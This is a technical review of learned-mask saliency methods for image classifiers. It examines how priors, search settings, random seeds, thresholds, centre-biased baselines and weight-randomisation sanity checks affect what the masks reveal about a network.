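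Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples because the pixels in the subsets are unmodified. This distinction is weaker than they suggest, because the search still modifies the image by choosing which 95% of it to erase.

### What larger subsets mean

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, ensembling, averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and needed larger subsets than its members did. The second, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in both training and testing, and it also led to larger subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images by 1 point but raised accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions from 75.1% to 80.4%.

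Both remedies improve the classifier in some way, but a larger subset isn't necessarily more meaningful. People did better with more pixels in the human test, and Carter and colleagues infer from this that larger subsets are more meaningful. However, an ensemble could need more pixels just because the search has to satisfy five networks at once, each with different weaknesses.

Subset size is also a poor predictor of misclassification. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that on ImageNet their subsets were larger, by 2.6% of the image area. Across their 15 networks, the average subset ranged from 5% of the image for some of the largest recent models to 25% for an Inception model. They suggest that very small subsets may indicate overfitting or robustness to missing pixels. The networks with the smallest subsets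 were among the most accurate.

### Do robust networks give tidier masks?

Adversarial training uses images altered to increase a network's error, so that small changes no longer cause it to make mistakes. If scattered masks came from the oddities of ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks should yield coherent masks without strong priors.

Adversarial training does improve gradient maps. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) showed mathematically that it tends to concentrate importance on few inputs in one-layer networks, and found the same effect in deeper ones. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) examined why the gradient maps of robust networks match the image better. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) showed that the usual form of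 adversarial training acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient, which pushes small values towards zero. In effect, the training imposes the prior on the network instead of the map, and so changes how the network responds.

The improvement has limits. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), some maps of robust networks were still noisy or marked dark, irrelevant regions. The maps also differed between networks whose training differed only in the random seed, and changed with the strength of the attack used in training.

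Learned masks give less support for the idea. Carter and colleagues ran backward selection on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the pixel subsets still looked meaningless. They show only a few examples, but there is good reason to expect this result. Adversarial training protects a network against changes that are small at every pixel, so the network can still respond erratically when backward selection erases most of the image.

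*Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022) learned masks over image frequencies, which range from broad shapes (low) to fine detail (high). The masks for an adversarially trained network put more weight on low frequencies than those for an ordinary network. This suggests that a smooth mask would lose less of what a robust network uses than of what an ordinary one uses. However, the masks for the robust network were learned from attacked images and the others from clean ones, so the images may account for part of the difference.

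Architecture matters too. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) searched for minimal sets of patches that keep the network nearly as confident as it is on the full image. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network became more like it, relying less on combinations of parts and more on any one of several alternatives. These minimal sets can therefore reveal real differences between networks when the search works with patches. To settle whether weaker priors suit robust networks, researchers would need to run the same mask search, with the same gradually reduced TV penalty, on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a network.

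### What a smooth mask still detects

Smooth masks can still reveal some abnormal behaviour. Fong and Vedaldi added barely visible noise to photographs so that a network misclassified them, and learned a mask for the top predicted class of each clean and attacked image. They trained a separate classifier, an AlexNet, to tell the two kinds of mask apart. After training on 4,000 examples, it classified 93.6% of another 1,000 correctly, far more than with maps from competing methods.

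The priors were the same for both kinds of image and the photographs looked alike, so the masks must have reflected a difference in the network's response. But the masks for attacked images explained a wrong label, and that alone may account for the difference. Comparing them with masks for equally wrong labels on clean photographs would show whether they contain anything specific to the attack.

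When Fong and Vedaldi applied the masks to 5,000 attacked images, the network's original label returned to first place in 40.6% of them and was always among the top five. The masks may have found the regions where the attack had most effect. Blur also removes fine noise wherever it is applied, so blurring a region of the same size elsewhere would be a useful control.

### Two questions that need different priors

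The two sides are partly answering different questions. An investigator who wants to find out what *can* influence a network's decision should use weak priors, because an attacker or a broken camera may not produce smooth patterns, and every restriction on the mask may exclude a real failure. One confirmed subset is enough to show that the network will make a confident decision from those pixels, and Carter and colleagues establish this convincingly.

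Smooth masks with blur or generated content are better for finding out what *does* drive the network on ordinary photographs, because they keep the altered images closer to ordinary ones. But a smooth mask may miss a fine pattern on which the network relies. Carter and colleagues are right that a method biased towards human expectations could then mislead people into thinking that the network works as intended.

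A scattered mask is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on complete photographs. If the sky leads Inception-v3 to predict "traffic light", then replacing the sky in many photographs of traffic lights, without changing the lights, should lower the class score, and adding that sky to other street scenes should raise it.

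## How much of the map comes from settings, thresholds and starting points?

In Carter and colleagues' search, changing only the tie-breaking rule changed which pixels were selected. Mask searches by gradient descent involve many such implementation choices, and *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much some of them matter.

### Changing one setting at a time

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. All four classified every photograph correctly. For each photograph, they ran Fong and Vedaldi's deletion search with its published settings, ran it again with one setting changed, and compared the two maps. They tried a blur of 5 or 30 pixels instead of 10, and 10, 150 or 450 rounds instead of 300. In a third experiment, they started from random masks and changed only the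 seed, the number a program uses to generate its random values.

More blur made the ResNet-50 maps noisier and sparser, but those for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 smoother and more concentrated. Someone comparing the two networks could therefore reach different conclusions at different blur settings.

The number of rounds affected the map because the search often didn't settle on a final mask for ordinary networks. For a photograph of a studio couch, the ResNet-50 mask looked stable at rounds 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at rounds 289, 309, 319 and 449. The published method stops at round 300. On the adversarially trained network, the search reached its final mask within about 10 rounds.

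The table shows the effect of the seed. Similarity is 1 for identical maps. The figures after ± give the average standard deviation between seeds for the same photograph.

| Classifier | Similarity of maps | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
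| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.95 | 0.29 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |

Localisation error varies widely between seeds. The usual test counts each photograph as a hit or a miss, so the standard deviation across five seeds is zero when they all agree on a photograph and between 0.4 and 0.55 when they don't. An average standard deviation of 0.19 therefore means that the result depended on the seed for between a third and a half of the photographs.

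Averages over a whole dataset hide the seed's effect on individual images, because the hits it adds and the hits it removes roughly cancel out. Changing the blur, however, moved the average insertion score about 17 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the number of rounds moved it 74 times as much. The figure for rounds overstates the risk from any reasonable choice, because one of the tested values was 10 rounds, which is too few for the search on an ordinary network to make much progress.

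LIME was less stable than the mask search in the study, with a similarity between seeds of only 0.59 on GoogLeNet and 0.56 on ResNet-50. The mask search used the same penalties for all four classifiers but produced much steadier maps for the adversarially trained ones, so its instability depends on the network as well as on the settings. But stability alone is weak evidence for a map, because a method that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

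### Which ingredients of a trained masker matter

A masking network does not need a new search for each photograph, but its designer has even more choices to make. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), Phang, Park and Geras varied these choices one at a time. At each stage, they kept the version with the lowest localisation error and used it to test the next choice. Their masking network takes as input a ResNet-50 classifier's internal activations at five depths.

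They trained each version once with a fixed classifier and once with a classifier that kept training on masked images. In the second case, the masking network had to work with a pool of the classifier's past versions. The table gives the percentage of 50,000 held-out photographs for which the box missed the object.

| Version | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7 | 34.0 |
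| Preservation and deletion together | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Same, reading only the last two depths | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Same, with blur in the hidden part | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| Same, with generated content (two inpainters) | 39.4 and 39.6 | 33.6 and 38.7 |
| Same, with the first inpainter and all-or-nothing masks | 42.9 | 38.1 |

The deletion objective in the combined versions rewards the masking network for making the classifier uncertain instead of just lowering the score of one class. Combining this objective with preservation cut the error by 4 points for the fixed classifier, but by less than 1 point for the retrained one. The error also depended on the depth of the activations, rising to 48.2% with the fixed classifier and 71.9% with the retrained one when the masking network used only the earliest of the five.

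Neither generated content nor all-or-nothing masks reduced the error. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the inpainters, because the fixed-classifier versions reused penalty weights chosen without any filling. These weights matter, since Phang and colleagues found that tuning the area penalty separately for preservation and deletion helped a lot.

Retraining the classifier improved localisation, but it changed what the map explains. Phang and colleagues point out that a masking network trained in this way is trained to find every region that some classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Selecting designs by localisation error therefore favoured retraining, which makes the map less informative about the network under study.

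The masking network also needed very little training data. With 10 photographs per class instead of up to 1,250, its error on the official validation images was 38.5%. This was 0.7 points worse than using all the photographs for the same number of training steps, and 2.7 points worse than full training. Variety mattered more than quantity, as training on 10 photographs from each of 1,000 classes gave better results than training on 125 from each of 100 classes.

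A likely explanation is that the classifier's later layers already indicate where the objects are, so the masking network has little left to learn. Such maps therefore take little computation to produce, but a method can easily localise objects well without revealing much about how the classifier uses them. Phang and colleagues say that researchers should reconsider the measures used to evaluate saliency maps in light of this result.

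### Where the search starts

Fong and Vedaldi start their search from a blurred disc in the centre of the image. They choose the smallest disc that causes 99% of the drop in class score that blurring the whole image would cause. Fong and colleagues start their search for extremal perturbations from a mask that keeps the whole image visible.

The starting point can change the result even when the objective stays the same. Suppose six pixels in a row contribute 3, −1, 2, 0.5, −2 and 1, with a penalty of 0.25 for each kept pixel and 1 for each place where a kept pixel is next to a removed one. A program adds or removes one pixel at a time, always making the change that improves the total most, and stops when no change helps. If it starts with no pixels kept, it adds the first pixel and stops with a total of 1.75. If it starts with all six kept, it removes the fifth and then the sixth, and stops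 with a total of 2.5.

If every pixel is visible at the start, the total is 2. The program hides pixel 5, which raises the total to 2.25, and then pixel 6, which raises it to 2.5. It stops with pixels 1 to 4 visible, which is the best mask. If every pixel is hidden at the start, the program reveals pixel 1 and reaches 1.75. Revealing pixel 3 next would lower the total to 1.5, because the gain of 2 is smaller than the combined penalty for one more pixel and two more changes. Revealing any other pixel doesn't help either, so the program stops with only pixel 1 visible. Gradient descent on a real mask changes all the values together, but it can get stuck for the same reason.

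Bansal and colleagues argue that the centred disc strongly biases the search, and that it suits ImageNet because most of its photographs have the object in the middle. The bias is plausible because the disc already brings the score close to its minimum, so at first the objective improves mainly by shrinking the disc. Even if hiding a region outside the disc would also spoil the prediction, adding that region to the mask would lower the score very little. But Bansal and colleagues compared random starts with one another, not with the disc, so their experiment shows that the start matters without measuring how much the disc biases the map.

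A tighter constraint on shape may make the starting point matter less, as it seemed to for Karimzadeh and colleagues' contour. But their test doesn't establish how the method behaves when several separate objects would serve equally well.

### When several regions would do

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* used a grid search and found that some photographs have more than one small region that is sufficient for the network's classification. Two searches can therefore return different masks for the same photograph without either having failed. If either of a cat's ears is sufficient, a preservation search that returns one ear is correct, but the starting mask or the penalties may have determined which ear it returned.

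Comparing the final objective values from different starting points can help explain why the masks differ. If two different masks have nearly the same value, the photograph probably has several solutions. If one value is clearly worse, that search got stuck. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations. On ResNet-50, the seed changed the insertion score by about 9% of its mean, far less than it changed the localisation error, so many of the different maps may have been about equally good at finding supporting pixels. But the insertion score averages over many region sizes, so it would vary less than a pass-or-fail test anyway.

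Averaging the masks from several starting points could mislead readers. If half the runs mark the left ear and half mark the right, both ears have a value of 0.5 in the average, and a reader might conclude that the network relies on both ears, each to a moderate degree. Showing the two masks separately, with the class score for each, would be more accurate.

In a deletion search, by contrast, if either ear is sufficient, a successful mask has to cover both, because hiding only one leaves the score high. Several sufficient regions therefore can't by themselves explain a deletion map that changes with the seed. Either there are several ways to spoil the prediction, or the search is failing in some runs. Bansal and colleagues tested a deletion search, so search failure deserves more attention in their results than it would for a preservation search.

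### From a mask to a box

A localisation test needs a box, and the designer must decide which mask values belong inside it. Fong and Vedaldi tried three rules:

- The value threshold rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps pixels above α.
- The energy threshold keeps the highest pixels until they hold a share α of the map's total.
- The mean threshold keeps pixels above α times the map's average.

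In the six-pixel example from the first section, a search that stopped after five rounds gave mask values of 1, 0, 1, 0.625, 0 and 0.875. A value threshold of 0.9 keeps pixels 1 and 3, so the box covers three pixels. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds pixel 6, so the box covers the whole row. An energy threshold of 0.95 and a mean threshold of 0.5 both keep all four non-zero pixels, so the box again covers the whole row.

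Fong and Vedaldi chose α separately for each method and rule on held-out images. They then counted a box as correct if its overlap with the labelled box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. The table gives the error on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Map | Value threshold | Energy threshold | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
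| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

The learned masks ranked first of these six methods with the value threshold, second with the energy threshold and fourth with the mean threshold. A paper that reported only one column could therefore support quite different claims about the same maps, depending on the column. The masks' error hardly changed between thresholds, while guided backpropagation's varied by more than 8 points. The priors probably help keep the masks' error stable, because a compact mask with values close to 0 or 1 gives similar boxes over a wide range of thresholds.

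For this test, Fong and Vedaldi changed the method's usual settings. They made the area penalty ten times as large, reduced the exponent in the total variation (TV) penalty from 3 to 2, and lowered the scores of the top five predicted classes instead of one. The localisation results therefore don't directly measure the maps in the paper's main examples. Choosing α on labelled images also adds information about where people draw boxes, which doesn't come from the classifier.

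Small differences between saliency maps can become larger when the maps are converted to bounding boxes. When Bansal and colleagues changed the size of a sliding grey patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54, the ResNet-50 maps had an average similarity of 0.96, but the standard deviation of the localisation error for each photograph averaged 0.12. A few pixels near the threshold can move an edge of the box far enough to make a correct localisation incorrect.

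### From a mask to a point

The pointing game avoids boxes by using only the map's highest point. An extremal mask has no single highest point because nearly all its values are 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues therefore added together masks computed for four areas, blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose width was 9% of the image's shorter side, and used the highest point of the result.

Adding the masks favours pixels that appear in masks of several different areas, which is a reasonable way to find the most important part. The blur has a standard deviation of about 20 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, so two equal, very small spots less than 40 pixels apart merge into a single peak halfway between them. If the masks marked a dog's two eyes, the chosen point could fall between the eyes, where no mask had marked anything, and still count as a hit.

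The table compares the results with a baseline that always chooses the centre of the image. A photograph counts as difficult if the target class covers less than a quarter of it and at least two classes are present.

| Point | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Extremal perturbations, VGG16 | 88.0% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 45.9% |
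| Extremal perturbations, ResNet50 | 88.9% | 78.7% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 90.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% |

A score of 88% on PASCAL VOC is much less impressive given that choosing the image centre scores almost 70% without using the network or the image's content. The difficult photographs are a better test. On these, the extremal masks beat the centre by more than 30 points on VOC and 26 on COCO, so they do carry information about where objects are. The differences between extremal masks and Grad-CAM are much smaller, and which method scores higher depends on the network and dataset. The extremal perturbation results are averages over three runs, but the table doesn't give the spread between runs, which would help in judging these differences.

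On a subset of COCO, Fong and Vedaldi's earlier learned masks scored 37.5%, and always choosing the image centre scored 27.9%. Sliding a blurred, soft-edged circle of fixed size over the image scored 45.4%. Fong and Vedaldi take this as support for their choice of blur, even though their learned masks scored lower. The result also means that the extra freedom of a learned mask didn't help on this task.

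### Maps that ignore the image

Centre bias affects tests of the classifier's response too. The Gaussian bump that Gupta and colleagues placed at the centre of every image had an insertion score of 0.74, the same as their learned masks and higher than iGOS++. On Dabkowski and Gal's crop-based score, where lower is better, the bump did better than the learned masks (−0.97 against −0.90). Gupta and colleagues attribute these results to the objects being centrally placed.

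The bump is also compact, so its central position may not be the only reason for its score. The insertion test restores pixels in the bump's order, which reveals a growing disc containing complete pieces of the picture. Placing the same bump at random positions would show how much of the score comes from centring and how much from revealing a single connected region.

Other measures separated the bump from the learned masks. Its completeness was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the learned masks, and its deletion score of 0.66 was worse than a random map's 0.45. Still, a high insertion score on centred photographs is poor evidence that a method found anything specific to the network.

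Phang and colleagues also found that keeping the central half of every image scored −0.09 on the crop-based measure, where lower is better. All six of their maskers that used a fill with continuous masks did worse, scoring between −0.03 and 0.12. On localisation, a box around the entire image failed to localise the object in 50.9% of cases, compared with 68.1% for the central half. The size of a baseline box is therefore a setting too, and a careless choice can make a saliency method look much better than it is.

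### What a paper should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Learned masks don't fit it exactly, because their values are not shares that add up to the class score, but most of the items carry over:

| Checklist item | What it would cover for a learned mask |
|---|---|
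| Model and output | The network, and whether the class score is before or after the softmax |
| Feature definition and display | Mask resolution, smoothing, thresholds, and any summing or blurring before a test |
| Reference and perturbation | What replaces hidden pixels, including the blur width or the inpainter |
| Sampling and approximation | Starting mask, learning rate, number of rounds, stopping rule, seeds and the spread between runs |
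| Evidence and known failures | Results on faithfulness and stability, and failures likely for this method and dataset |

The checklist also includes the mathematical properties that a method guarantees. The equivalent for a mask search would be to state which limits every mask must satisfy and which are only penalties. It would also help to report the penalty weights, the range of values tried and the measure used to choose among them. That measure matters because it can change the method itself. Phang and colleagues chose designs by localisation error, and this led them to retrain the classifier.

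Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of stability as well as one of faithfulness. They also warn that localisation tests don't separate agreement with human labels from agreement with the model. For masks, it would also help to include a baseline that ignores the image but has the same area and smoothness as the learned masks. This would separate the advantage of a convenient size or shape from what the search found.

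Repeating a search with different starts and nearby settings multiplies the computation, so it may be impractical for every photograph in a large dataset. It is much easier when an argument depends on a few maps. For the photograph of chocolate sauce, a researcher could run the search from the centred disc, an open mask and several random masks, then repeat it with slightly different penalties and blur widths. Reporting how often the spoon appears, and the class score for each mask, would give readers much better grounds for trusting the example than a single map with tuned settings.

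## Does the map change when the model does?

Repeating a search with different settings shows how much of a map depends on the designer's choices. To find out how much depends on the network, a researcher can change the network while keeping the image and all settings fixed. The simplest way is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. A more laborious way is to train networks on images in which the researcher has chosen the region that contains the evidence.

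### Replacing the learned weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the weight randomisation test, which compares the map for a trained network with the map for a network of the same architecture with random weights. The cascading version starts at the last layer and randomises one more layer at each step, computing a new map each time, until no learned weights remain. The other version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

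They tested gradient maps and several related methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. They cited mask searches as related work but didn't test any. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM clearly changed when they randomised the model's weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

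When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they took the sign of each value into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

A saliency map from a network with random weights can show a bird because edges in the image still appear in the map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed this effect in a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. Where the image is uniform, all nine respond alike, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge they respond differently, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map.

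### How mask searches did

The published results for mask searches are favourable but limited. Fong and colleagues ran extremal perturbations on VGG16, searching for preservation and deletion at once, while randomising the network's weights from the last layer to the first. They report that the masks became "significantly different", but they show this with pictures and give no measure of similarity.

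Gupta and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-18 and, judging by eye, found the maps less coherent than those of the trained network. This is a weaker finding, because a less coherent map may still mark the same part of the photograph.

Phang and colleagues report that their trained masking networks also pass this test, because the maps become less similar to the originals as more of the classifier's layers are randomised. This result is harder to interpret when the masking network reads the classifier's activations. Unless the researcher retrains the masking network for each randomised classifier, it receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its map could change for that reason alone.

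Jalwana and colleagues argue that methods without outside influence pass the test, and that sharpening a map with heuristics or priors leads to failure. Their own method, CAMERAS, passes on a ResNet, where its map changes as soon as the last layer is randomised. Guided Grad-CAM fits their argument, since Grad-CAM passes alone but fails when multiplied by the sharper map from guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation fails because it alters the gradient rule, not because it limits the map's size or smoothness. Extremal perturbation maps have a strict smoothness constraint and still change, so a prior on the mask doesn't by itself cause failure.

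We should expect mask searches to pass randomisation tests, because they use the class score to choose the mask. If randomisation reversed the sign of every contribution in a linear model, a map of absolute values would stay the same, but a preservation mask would keep the pixels it used to hide.

### What a pass leaves open

The six-pixel example, with contributions of 3, −1, 2, 0.5, −2 and 1, shows that a pass can mean little. The best run of three consecutive pixels is 1 to 3. Replacing the model with its mirror image changes the contributions to 1, −2, 0.5, 2, −1 and 3, and moves the best run to pixels 4 to 6.

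The two masks don't overlap, so the method passes as clearly as possible. Yet each mask includes a pixel that counts against the class, pixel 2 in the first and pixel 5 in the second, only because the constraint requires an unbroken run. The designer fixed the run's length and shape, so the model determined only its position.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Grad-CAM, for example, passes the test for this sensitivity, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that most methods of its type can mark pixels that the network cannot use.

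Maps can also differ when the model stays the same. When Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed of Fong and Vedaldi's search, the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average similarity of 0.72. If maps from a trained and a random network are about that similar, the comparison does not show that the search responds to the weights. A proper test would therefore run the search on each network with several seeds and check whether maps differ more between networks than between seeds.

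### Noise passes most easily

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the weight randomisation test disagreed with a test of how well maps track the network's output. Guided backpropagation does badly under weight randomisation, but when they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation identified influential patches much better than gradient maps or integrated gradients.

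One reason lies in the similarity measure. A common choice, the structural similarity index, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

(2 × covariance + C) ÷ (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

where C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random noise would therefore get an excellent score without using the network at all.

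When the test is used to compare priors, removing the total variation (TV) penalty could improve the result merely by making the masks more erratic. Two scattered masks that each cover a fifth of an image will rarely coincide, but two smooth masks of the same size may overlap by chance over a large area.

The other reason is that randomising the last layers leaves much of the network intact. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so a correct map leaves the grass unmarked before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the network's skip connections carry signals around that layer.

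Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two equal-sized groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. A map may therefore keep marking the same regions because the partly randomised network still depends on them.

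Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation has an effect, and shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. They don't dispute that a map should depend on the weights.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, later tried to repair the test by proposing two versions. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation, instead of using similarity measures. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two versions.

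The complexity version of the test would be hard to interpret for learned masks, because a contour described by 13 numbers can't become much more complex, whatever happens to the network. A low score might therefore reflect the strictness of the prior. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the original test as a measure of fidelity.

### Deciding where the evidence lies

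Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two maps can then be similar even if the method is faithful to both networks.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular region. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. For the same picture, a faithful method should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

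For photographs, they placed two small ImageNet images together, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always came from the first image's group of five classes, so the baboon carried no information about the label. After training, the maps marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the extra training marked both images. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks, although it had failed the original test.

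Yona and Greenfeld tested only those two methods and presented example maps without scores. Their design would also suit mask searches well. A researcher could run extremal perturbations at a fixed area on both digit networks and count how often the mask covers the right object. The picture and the priors would be identical, so only the networks could explain a consistent difference.

Other researchers have built datasets for such tests. Yang and Kim (2019) made images that combine foreground and background objects, and Arras, Osman and Samek created CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for comparing maps with a known right answer. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* also describes applying an explanation method to a simple model whose reasoning the researcher can read directly, as in the six-pixel example, which is worked by hand.

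These tests assume that the network uses the intended region. High accuracy supports this assumption, and the review recommends reporting it. The network for espresso and baboon pairs reached only about 77% accuracy, so some of its answers may depend on something other than the relevant image. A prior can also score well by matching the shape of the planted evidence, as Li and colleagues' rule for square watermarks did.

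### Moving the evidence

A researcher can also keep the network fixed and move the object in the image. Gupta and colleagues made a version of their Imagenette test in which each image is a random corner of the original photograph, enlarged to full size, which usually shifts the object away from the middle. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary, centred images.

| Map | Completeness, centred | Completeness, corner | Soundness, centred | Soundness, corner |
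|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Bump at the centre | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The fixed bump loses the most on both scores, as we would expect of a map that ignores the image. Gupta and colleagues' masks lose some completeness but no soundness, so they depend less on a central object.

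Gupta and colleagues infer from the bump's decline that its earlier success came from objects being centred. The insertion scores support this less strongly. The bump's score fell from 0.74 to 0.62, but the learned masks' score also fell, from 0.74 to 0.64, and the random map's fell from 0.45 to 0.35. Most of the bump's loss may therefore come from the corner images being harder to classify.

### Running the search on random networks

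Weight randomisation could also measure what a prior contributes. The designer would run the same search, with the same image and settings, on many fully randomised networks. Any features their masks share can't come from learned weights. The designer would then compare these shared features with the trained network's mask.

Suppose an image has six pixels, the mask must be an unbroken run of three, and each random model draws its six contributions independently from the same distribution. Moving the run one step to the right drops one pixel and adds another, so the score is equally likely to rise or fall. The first and last runs each have a 5/16 chance of being the best, and the two between them each have a 3/16 chance.

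| Pixel | Contribution in the original model | In its best run of three? | Random models whose best run includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 31% |
| 2 | −1 | Yes | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 69% |
| 4 | 0.5 | No | 69% |
| 5 | −2 | No | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | No | 31% |

If the mask could take any shape, every pixel would have a 50% chance of being included. The constraint alone therefore favours the middle, because more runs pass through it. In a photograph, a disc-shaped mask that must fit inside the frame would favour the centre for the same reason.

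The table also shows why simply subtracting the random result from the trained one is a mistake. Pixel 3 is common in the random masks, but it is also the second most important pixel in the original model. A marked region that also appears in the random masks is weaker evidence about the network, but it is not necessarily wrong.

The average position also doesn't show every effect of the prior. Pixel 2 appears in half the random masks, as often as it would without the constraint, but the original model's mask includes it only because it lies between pixels 1 and 3. The designer would have to repeat both searches without the constraint to detect this. The best three pixels for the original model are then 1, 3 and 6.

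With weighted penalties, a deletion search on a random network can return an almost empty mask. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, deletion can lower the target class's probability by at most 0.001, far less than the penalty for hiding a single sharp-edged cell at Fong and Vedaldi's settings. The designer might then wrongly conclude that the prior contributes nothing. A fixed-area search avoids this because its mask must have the requested area.

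Another solution is Adebayo and colleagues' second test, in which they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network can be confident about its training images, so the penalties would compete with a class score of normal size. However, its weights are learned, so its masks would partly reflect whatever details it used to memorise each image.

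A fully random network still has its architecture, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a prior in its own right. The edges in its gradient maps come from the image and the convolutions, not from a mask penalty. Comparing random networks with and without the mask priors would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the mask priors.

Gupta and colleagues ran part of this control. They showed maps for their randomised ResNet-18 with and without TV, and with and without upsampling. But they randomised only the last layer, so the maps could still reflect learned features, and they didn't measure how similar the random and trained maps were. A fuller control could use Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, with the decisive image placed where masks from random networks seldom fall. If the trained network's mask still covered that image, neither the prior nor the architecture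 would be a likely explanation.
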